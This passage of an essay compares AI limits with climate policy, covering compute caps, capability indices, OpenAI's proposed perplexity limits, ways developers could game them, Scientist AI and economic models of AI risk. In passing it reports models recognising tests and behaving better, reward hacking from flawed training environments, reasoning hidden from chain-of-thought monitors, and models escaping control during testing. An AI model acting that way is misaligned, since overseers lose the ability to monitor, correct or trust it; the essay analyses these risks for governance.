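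A global cap on training compute would be a counterpart to the carbon budget. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, proposes that governments ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which it describes as around the size of ChatGPT. Only a single international institute could exceed that limit. The paper also proposes a lower "danger threshold". A company that wanted to train a model between the two limits would first have to show a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low.

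Miotti's cap applies to each model, not to the world's total. That makes sense, because a hundred training runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP produce a hundred modest models, not one that took 10<sup>26</sup>. But it also means that training compute lacks the property that lets countries share out a carbon budget, since the world's total FLOP is a poor guide to how capable the best model is.

A bigger difficulty is that the same amount of compute produces more capability every year. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. If CO2 behaved the same way, a tonne emitted next year would warm the planet nearly three times as much as a tonne emitted this year.

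At that rate, a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP set in late 2023 would by late 2026 allow models as capable as those that needed about 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in late 2023. That is a factor of about 23, but given the interval, the true factor could be anywhere from 6 to nearly 150. Miotti expects this problem and wants the institute to keep revising the thresholds. But to do that well, the institute would need to know what methods developers had discovered, and developers guard those closely.

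This problem already affects existing laws. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and many took far less. Anthropic has been asking since June for the legal threshold to be lowered to 10<sup>25</sup>. If efficiency keeps improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, that tenfold cut would offset about 27 months of progress.

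Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does while answering. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that most frontier AI laws assume capability comes from scaling up the initial training, while companies have turned to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before replying. The same trained model can be more or less capable depending on how long it runs before answering.

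### Capability indices

Hundreds of benchmarks directly measure particular AI skills, but each one becomes useless once models start to score close to 100%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an attempt to get around this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale. A statistical method jointly estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

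The index reflects everything that goes into a finished model, including improvements that training compute doesn't measure. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A limit on the index would also not need constant revision as training becomes more efficient, since a score of 180 would count the same however efficiently the developer trained the model.

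The index would still make an odd budget. Two models that score 150 are not equivalent to one that scores 300, and nobody knows whether going from 130 to 140 adds as much danger as going from 170 to 180. The score also depends partly on the tester's effort. Anthropic runs its own version of the index, and 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the public one. Because the index averages many skills, a model could become much better at designing viruses while its score hardly changed.

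A limit that depends on the results of internal testing may also come too late. A developer can only measure the finished model once it exists, and the model might escape control during that testing.

### OpenAI's proposal

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. Perplexity describes the model between these two stages, so it is available before reinforcement learning begins.

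Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains log-perplexity, also called the loss, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it does the same for each of the other tokens. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that gave three correct tokens 50%, 25% and 80% would score (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3 = 0.77. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

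OpenAI's chief scientist proposed on 22 November 2026 that the industry set limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. He argues that surprising new abilities mainly appear as prediction improves, so perplexity could provide warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for, even if AI systems took over most of the research.

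OpenAI published its own log-perplexity scores, measured on code from its codebase that the models had not seen in training. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. The table combines several of these scores with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index, as 机器之心 reports them. The middle column converts each log-perplexity into the typical (geometric average) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

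| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% | – |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 50%, but does not know what those abilities will be. Pachocki also expects that by then today's main methods of auditing models will work less well and models will recognise more often that they are being tested.

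OpenAI could get there soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, finds that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about eleven weeks and 0.68 in four months at the faster rate. At the older rate, it would take almost a year and a half to reach even 0.70.

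Commentators disagree about which rate to use. The pseudonymous author gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from all the delayed progress at once. If so, the fast rate mostly reflects catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

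The window is a forecast, not the proposed limit. Pachocki asks developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", in a paragraph that David Manheim (2026) quotes in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. Developers would not cross the first limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the current practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An industry standard would define both the limit and what developers must achieve to pass it, and further limits would follow.

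Altman and Brockman followed with their own statement a week later. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. The statement does not give a value for that threshold, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for violations.

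### What perplexity leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan praises OpenAI for publishing its data and publishes Anthropic's in return. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The table shows the most obvious one. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same log-perplexity, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test data, but their index scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed from GPT-4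 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have looked strict but permitted nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time.

Perplexity still tracks capability over longer periods. Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a loss of 0.250 and an index score of 169.9, while Anthropic's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. But the relationship between the two measures keeps changing. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that improvement on the index has not sped up in 2026 nearly as much as improvement in OpenAI's perplexity. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's later hypothesis that models differ in how well they use a longer answer.

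*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, even in a simple case, the more accurate model does not always get the better (lower) score. Suppose two models must choose between two possible next words ten times. One gives the correct word a probability of 60% every time, so it always picks correctly, and its log-perplexity is 0.51. The other gives the correct word 99% nine times and 40% once, so it makes one mistake, but its log-perplexity is 0.10 because the measure depends on confidence as well as on being right.

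Manheim noticed a further problem with comparing companies on the day of the proposal. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If a passage has a total surprise of 100 units, a model that splits it into 100 tokens scores 1.0 per token, and one that splits it into 140 scores 0.71, even though they predicted the passage equally well. A limit based on the per-token score would therefore make Anthropic look much closer to the line than it is. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* uses an easy fix, which is to multiply each model's average by its own number of tokens and then divide by the same number for every model. OpenAI employees said much the same in reply to the criticism, and added that they had not made a specific proposal.

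A common test text would be harder to arrange. OpenAI's 0.732 and Anthropic's 0.225 come from different private collections, so nobody can use them to tell which company is ahead. No developer could train on the common text, so an outside body would probably have to keep it.

### Gaming the measure

When a measure that people used only for information becomes an official target, they have a reason to change the number without changing what it stands for. Kaplan thinks perplexity is especially exposed to this. A developer could change how it winds down pretraining, or train the model partly on something other than predicting the next token. Either change would make the model's perplexity look worse, and so further from the limit, without making the finished model less capable. The developer would lose almost nothing, since customers do not choose models by their perplexity. To get a worse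 score on a capability index, it would have to make its product worse or lie about the results.

Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is, because it assigns zero probability to tokens that do occur. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivially easy but still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most of the alternatives. Both may be right. Developers who sincerely want a common limit could learn a lot from perplexity, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty between rivals who suspect each other of cheating.

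Some emitters misreport their emissions, but scientists can check the totals independently by measuring CO2 in the air. If countries understated their emissions by enough, the reported totals would not match the measurements. An AI model leaves no such trace outside the company that trained it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, which is the closest substitute so far.

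Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining might make AI more dangerous, because developers could put a smaller pretrained model through far more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how even one of them awards points can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated audits, where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, the smallest of four recent models, Haiku 5.5, had the worst score at 3.19, compared with 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

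This is weak evidence. It covers four models from one company, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to realise it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for that reason. OpenAI's side also has a serious argument, which is that better pretraining lets a model work out more without writing its reasoning down, leaving a monitor less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitors to improve as well.

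### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov tried to estimate how much a perplexity limit would achieve. The study covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Ivanov measured the perplexity of each underlying pretrained model, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's score on Epoch's index from that perplexity and the release date.

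The formula explains 90% of the variation. It implies that the index would still rise by 6.9 points a year if perplexity stayed the same. The best open-weight models have been improving by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of that pace would remain, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ord had objected that OpenAI tested on code, which developers now emphasise more in training, but Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts.

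A gain of 40 points that normally takes three years would take almost six. That could be very valuable if researchers used the extra years well, and Ivanov says halving the pace might be the right amount of slowing. But capability would still eventually pass any given level, whereas warming roughly stops when the world stops adding CO2.

Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate carries over to the leading closed models, and a real limit might slow progress less than the estimate suggests. The 52% comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining and put much of their money and talent into it. Under a limit, they would move those resources to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so progress at fixed perplexity would probably speed up. But a limit could slow progress more than the estimate suggests if those methods need ever better pretrained models to keep working.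 Given this uncertainty, Ivanov's "at most halve" is about the strongest claim anyone can make.

In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that developers held below a perplexity limit would keep discovering better methods, which could all come into use at once if the limit were lifted or a rival stole them. Emissions limits don't have this problem, because a country that emits less this year does not build up a reserve of warming to release later. Stein-Perlman would rather restrict computing power or make developers wait before they use a new model.

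### Ceilings and totals

Countries share a carbon budget, so every tonne one country emits leaves less for the others, and they argue over how much each deserves. A limit on perplexity or training compute applies to each developer separately, like a speed limit, so one developer reaching it takes nothing away from the rest. Such a limit avoids the dispute over shares, which is the most bitter in climate negotiations, but it does not cap the total risk, which still grows with the number of developers who reach the limit.

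No known fact about AI determines where the ceiling should go. Climate negotiators chose 1.5 °C for political reasons, but they could then use physics to calculate a range of permissible emissions. Nobody has an equivalent for perplexity of the figure of 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied to OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Pachocki does not claim to know what will appear at 0.70. Even if somebody could predict the abilities, the harm would still depend on who used them and how well the safeguards worked.

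Kaplan instead proposes combining perplexity, as an early warning, with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking that speedup, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its computing power. Several measures are harder to game than one number and probably closer to what matters, but they are also harder to write into a treaty, since the parties would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict.

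The common-limit argument is therefore much weaker for AI in its original form, where the world sets a total and divides it. The pricing argument is weaker too, because a charge on harm needs a unit like the tonne. A limit could still slow AI down, and any of the measures could roughly serve that purpose. Or it could hold developers at a certain point until they have shown that their safeguards work, as OpenAI proposes. This second use depends less on a perfect measure, because stopping at 0.72 rather than 0.70 matters little if developers do stop and the test for going further is good. Stein-Perlman doubts that such a test exists or that anyone will find one soon. If Stein-Perlman is right, developers at the limit will have to choose between waiting indefinitely and going ahead on weak evidence.

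## Harm as a by-product and harm from the capability itself

Limits on training compute, test scores or perplexity all restrict how capable a model can become, and customers pay for capability. A limit on CO2 restricts a by-product that electricity customers aren't paying for. If a power company can deliver the same electricity without emitting CO2, its customers may pay more but lose nothing else.

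### Growth without emissions

Energy economists use a formula called the Kaya identity to break emissions into four factors. The IPCC writes it as F = P × (G/P) × (E/G) × (F/E), where F is CO2 emissions, P population, G national income and E energy use. In words, emissions equal population × income per person × energy per unit of income × carbon per unit of energy. The formula is true by definition, because everything on the right except F cancels out, but it shows where a government can act.

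A hypothetical country has 10 million people who each earn $40,000 a year. It uses 1.5 kilowatt-hours of energy per dollar of income and emits 0.2 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, which comes to 120 million tonnes a year. Over the next decade, population grows by 5% and income per person by 20%, while energy per dollar falls by 15% and carbon per kilowatt-hour by 30%. The economy is then 26% larger and emissions are 25% lower, at 90 million tonnes. If carbon per kilowatt-hour fell to zero, energy emissions would be zero however rich the country became.

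Many countries have moved in this direction. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), by the British research group ECIU, examined 113 countries and found 43 whose emissions fell while their economies grew between 2015 and 2023, up from 32 in the decade before the Paris Agreement. The 43 countries produce 46% of the world's income. In another 40, emissions rose more slowly than income, which is progress but still adds to warming. A country could not get onto the list by moving its steelworks abroad, because the data include emissions from making imported goods, as Green explains in *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*.

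The world as a whole has not yet cut emissions while growing its economy. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) puts this year's change in fossil emissions between a fall of 1.5% and a rise of 0.6%. Growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Corinne Le Quéré, who led the study behind that estimate, thinks faster growth in clean energy could start to bring global emissions down within a few years. Parrique, in *A response to Corinne Le Quéré*, calls green growth a "zombie theory" that evidence has repeatedly refuted.

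Critics have a fair point about speed because of the remaining third. But we can cut carbon without cutting energy as long as clean power can replace dirty power, and for most electricity it clearly can.

### Misuse and the same skill in different hands

A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may want the same answer from an AI model, such as how a virus evades the immune system, which can help someone design either a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Technologies that can be used for both benefit and harm are called dual-use. Nobody has found an equivalent of the Kaya identity for them, in which the harmful part is a separate factor that could shrink while the useful part grew.

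Even researchers who believe that AI can be safe by design accept that its capabilities can themselves be a source of harm. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system meant to have no goals of its own, but concede that a user could still ask it to help design a biological weapon or write propaganda tailored to particular voters.

Developers therefore mostly leave the skill in the model and try to separate harmful requests, or the people making them, from legitimate ones. The drawbacks can be fairly small. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that filters trained to catch questions about chemical and biological weapons cut the success rate of attempts to trick a model from 86% to 4.4%. The filters increased computing by about 24% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. That was an early version, so both increases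 may well shrink.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from acquiring dangerous capabilities by removing texts related to biological threats before training. The model's unrelated abilities did not suffer, and it resisted a good deal of later training on the missing material. But it could still use the dangerous information when somebody supplied it in a prompt. Most customers would lose nothing from the filtering, but some biologists, such as vaccine researchers, presumably would, because their work draws on some of the removed material.

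### Whether agency is the carbon of AI

Loss of control is a more open question. Pessimists argue that a system able to run a business has to plan months ahead, understand what people want and find ways around obstacles. If it pursued a goal its developers had not intended, those abilities would help it avoid being switched off. Optimists reply that a system can have these abilities without having goals of its own.

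*AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) compares AI to electricity generation. It uses "Property X" to mean the combination of agent-like behaviour, long-range planning and strategic awareness (understanding the world in terms of power and influence). AI capability corresponds to the amount of electricity the world can generate, and Property X to the carbon emitted in generating it. Danger arises when both are high. Society could cap capability, cap Property X or solve alignment, which the paper compares to perfect carbon capture.

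They think most of the benefits would survive a cap on Property X, including new drugs and materials, medical diagnosis, fusion energy, food production and art. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is rated "none/low" for Property X, while Gato, a system that could play games and control a robot arm, is rated "high". They expect the losses to be in long-term financial and strategic planning, military operations and autonomous scientific discovery.

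The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they admit that Property X has no settled definition or measure. More importantly, the analogy fails because generating more electricity does not make each kilowatt-hour dirtier, whereas Matteucci and colleagues expect more capable systems to model the world better and so gain strategic awareness. If they are right, Property X tends to rise with capability unless developers work to hold it down. A low rating also does not protect against misuse, since a tool that designed viruses on request could score as low as AlphaFold.

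### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues have the most detailed proposal for limiting dangerous agency. They argue that it requires intelligence, some means of acting on the world, and goals, in the sense of preferring one outcome to another. A chess program has a goal in this sense because it picks moves to win, but a program trained only to give accurate probabilities does not. Removing any one of the three should prevent most loss of control. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to state how probable something is.

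Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how training might achieve this. Ordinary language models learn to imitate text, including text by people who lie or want to stay alive. Scientist AI would instead store most texts as records that someone made a claim, and treat the truth of the claim as a separate unknown. A plea for survival would then be evidence about its writer rather than text to imitate.

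The second requirement is that training never rewards an answer for what happens after somebody acts on it. Suppose a system forecasts bank runs, and its developers reward it whenever a forecast comes true. Since a forecast of a run can start one, the system could learn to cause runs. Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data, so training would not reward it for making its own predictions come true.

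The 2026 paper also proves that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. Here *R* is the largest share that would be dangerous among all the predictors that fit the training data equally well, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Those two numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the real ones being small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, and they expect *C* to be modest because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. Their reasoning about *R* is convincing if the errors are independent. If a random predictor had a one-in-ten chance of each false reassurance, and a disaster required twenty of them, only one predictor in 10<sup>20</sup>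 would give all twenty. But one hidden flaw could produce them all. They argue that such flaws are also rare, but they don't measure how rare. They also specify what the step that sorts claims from facts must achieve, but they don't give an algorithm for it.

### What customers want from AI

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio co-leads, works on the principle that an AI can understand the world without having preferences about it. In its summary of the proof, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of prediction, but in 2026 the leading developers compete to sell agents that write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A customer who wants a program written has limited use for the probability that a program would work. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that competition between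 companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems.

Scientist AI could not use reinforcement learning that rewards effects on the world, so a developer that chose it might give up some capability. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 on the capability index, which Lorica largely attributes to reinforcement learning, gives a rough idea of how much. At the recent pace, that is about a year and a half of progress. This probably overstates the loss, because some of o3's gain comes from reasoning at length about problems with fixed answers, and Scientist AI would have its own way of doing that. Still, a company that fell a year behind its rivals would lose a lot of customers.

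Users can also easily turn a predictor into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve some goal, carrying out that action, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop and call for safeguards and laws against its misuse. A company that buys a predictor has an obvious commercial reason to turn it into an agent, whereas buyers of wind power have no reason to add the carbon emissions back. LawZero itself is now researching agentic extensions.

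Its more practical proposal is to use Scientist AI as a guardrail. An ordinary agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. In Matteucci's analogy, the guardrail is closer to carbon capture than to wind power. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so a developer might have to build and run two frontier systems while selling the work of only one.

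The optimists therefore have a good case in forecasting, diagnosis and much of science, where people want answers and can act on them themselves. Much of the industry's effort goes into autonomous work, where the optimists have a research programme but have not yet produced a product.

### Using a technology with its risk, or going without

When a technology's benefit and danger cannot be separated, society has to accept both or neither. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) compares this choice to playing Russian roulette for a large prize. Life improves greatly if the technology works, but civilisation may not survive if it fails.

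Baum puts advanced AI in this category, along with solar geoengineering, which would spray particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within five to ten years, so if a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, the warming it had held back would return quickly, when people were least able to cope. Solar panels, bicycles and fusion power pose no such dilemma. Climate policymakers can mostly avoid the dilemma as long as clean energy is available, and face it only if cutting emissions fails.

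Whether to launch a risky technology also depends on how dangerous the world is without it. Baum imagines an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone, in a world with a 60% chance of dying out from something else. If success removed the other threats, launching the AI would improve the odds of survival. Baum concludes that reducing poverty and emissions would also reduce AI risk, since desperate people accept worse gambles. But the example leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer.

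The economist Charles Jones models this choice in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The figures here come from the 2023 working paper. Society's only decision is how many years, *T*, to run an advanced AI. During that time, consumption grows at a rate *g* and humanity faces a yearly extinction risk *δ*. By the end, consumption is *e*<sup>*gT*</sup> times its starting level, and the chance that humanity has survived is *e*<sup>−*δT*</sup>.

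Running advanced AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times a person's yearly consumption of $40,000. That multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. Society should stop running the AI when the multiple reaches *g*/*δ*, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of catastrophe. With growth of 10% a year and a risk of 1%, it should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

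How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, the parameter that Weitzman set at 2. When it is 1, the multiple rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so it goes from six to ten only once people are *e*<sup>4</sup>, or 55, times richer. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction, which is worth accepting in the model. When risk aversion is 2, the multiple reaches ten once consumption has risen by 57%, so society should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is only five, which is below six, so society should never start. Jones says that the 1% and 2% are made up.

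A second version treats the danger as a single gamble at adoption. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept in return for different benefits.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

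With risk aversion of 2 or more, even limitless wealth justifies little risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can benefit a person. But longer lives can justify considerable risk, because the lives saved by, for example, a cure for cancer can be weighed directly against the lives an AI might take. This result relies on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and anyone who does should accept lower risks than those in the table.

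Jones also leaves out spending on safety, so the model fixes the ratio of growth to danger. Suppose risk aversion is 2 and a safer AI produces half the growth (5% a year) at a tenth of the danger (0.1% a year). By Jones's formula, society should run it until consumption is 7.3 times as high, at a total risk of 3.9%. With the original system, it should stop at 1.57 times, at a total risk of 4.4%. The safer system would take 40 years to reach its stopping point, and the model ignores this delay, but the comparison suggests that even very expensive safeguards could be worth buying if they cut the danger tenfold. This strengthens the insurance argument, since a safer equivalent would reduce the part of the premium that consists of benefits forgone.

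### Pricing without a clean equivalent

A carbon tax works mainly by making people switch to cleaner energy. A coal plant emits about 1 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, so a tax of $50 a tonne adds 5 cents to the price of each kilowatt-hour. If coal power costs 6 cents and wind power costs 8, the tax raises coal to 11 and buyers switch to wind. They pay 2 cents more than before, and the emissions from that coal power are eliminated. If there were no wind power, they would pay the full 5 cents more and use less electricity only as far as they could tolerate.

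A charge on training compute or capability would resemble a tax on all electricity, clean or dirty. It would make AI more expensive without giving anybody a reason to choose a safer kind. To encourage switching, the rate would have to depend on the danger, with a discount for systems that lack goals or have well-tested filters. Such a charge could reduce some misuse. If filters add 24% to a developer's computing costs, any larger surcharge on unfiltered models would make installing filters the cheaper option, provided an inspector could check that the filters worked. The charge could also steer hospitals and forecasters towards predictors like Scientist AI, if somebody builds one that performs well enough.

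Autonomous agents have no safer substitute of similar ability, though alignment research may produce one. Until it does, a tax would reduce the danger mainly by reducing use, and a developer that expected to win the whole market might simply pay it. If the risk were as high as 2% a year, the level at which never starting is the best choice in Jones's model, a government would do better to ban such systems than to tax them.

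## How long each risk takes to unfold

In Jones's model, advanced AI is dangerous from the first year that society runs it. The harm from carbon dioxide takes longer to unfold, and many of the people who burn fossil fuels will die before the worst effects arrive.

### Delays in the two chains

Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira estimated in 2014 that a pulse of CO2 has its greatest effect on temperature about ten years after its release, and that most of that warming lasts for centuries. Ice responds to warming much more slowly. The IPCC projected in 2021 that if countries hold warming to about 1.5 °C, seas will rise by 0.28 to 0.55 metres by 2100 and by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years.

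Equipment also adds delay because it lasts for decades. A coal plant typically runs for about 40 years, so a government that approves one today is affecting emissions into the 2060s. A one-gigawatt plant that runs 60% of the time emits about 5 million tonnes of CO2 a year, or about 210 million over its life. About 600 such plants would use up the whole 130-billion-tonne budget for 1.5 °C. Diplomacy has been slow too. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 but did not adopt the Paris Agreement until 2015.

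An AI system can go from training to wide use in months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. Hospitals and banks take longer to rebuild their work around a new system, but that delay protects people only from harms that require wide use. It doesn't protect them from a terrorist with one copy or from developers losing control of a system before release.

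Lawmaking is slower than AI development. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In that time, OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-5. Climate law is also slow, but ice sheets respond to warming even more slowly.

### Discounting

Economists usually count a future loss as smaller than the same loss today, partly because money invested now will grow and partly because they expect people in the future to be richer. At a discount rate *r*, a loss *L* in *t* years counts as *L*/(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> today. At 3% a year, a loss of 100 a century from now counts as about 5 today, and one ten years from now counts as about 74.

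Climate economists have argued about *r* for decades. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used about 1.4%, and Nordhaus, who wanted the rate to match what investments earn, used about 5.5%. The table shows what a future loss of 100 is worth today at each rate.

| Years until the loss | 1.4% | 3% | 5.5% | Highest value divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96 | 92 | 85 | 1.1 |
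| 10 | 87 | 74 | 59 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 72 | 49 | 28 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 25 | 5 | 0.5 | 53 |

Suppose a government can spend 10 now to prevent a loss of 100. The spending is worthwhile at all three discount rates if the loss is ten years away, but only at Stern's rate if it is a century away. Someone who rejects strict climate policy because of a high discount rate therefore can't dismiss an AI catastrophe expected within a decade for the same reason.

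Discounting still matters in the AI debate, because extinction would also take away every year that followed. An income of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/*r*, which is 71 at a discount rate of 1.4% and 18 at 5.5%. Economists who use those rates will therefore disagree about the size of the loss by a factor of four, however soon it comes. The argument about climate catastrophe has always involved more than discounting. Weitzman thought that the extreme cases could easily outweigh the effect of discounting, although the worst warming in the 2009 article would take about two centuries to arrive.

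### The length of tasks

People disagree about how soon an AI catastrophe might happen. The closest thing to a measurement is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time for tasks on which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended.

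In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 197 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 a year and the second by almost 7. Forecasters have underestimated this growth. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast made that month that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Within weeks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, up from five for the model before it, although the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

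*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's test in November because it had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the newest models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete now doubles every 3.6 months. A working year is about 50 working weeks, so at that rate models would complete year-long tasks in 20 months, or in three years if the doubling time were 197 days.

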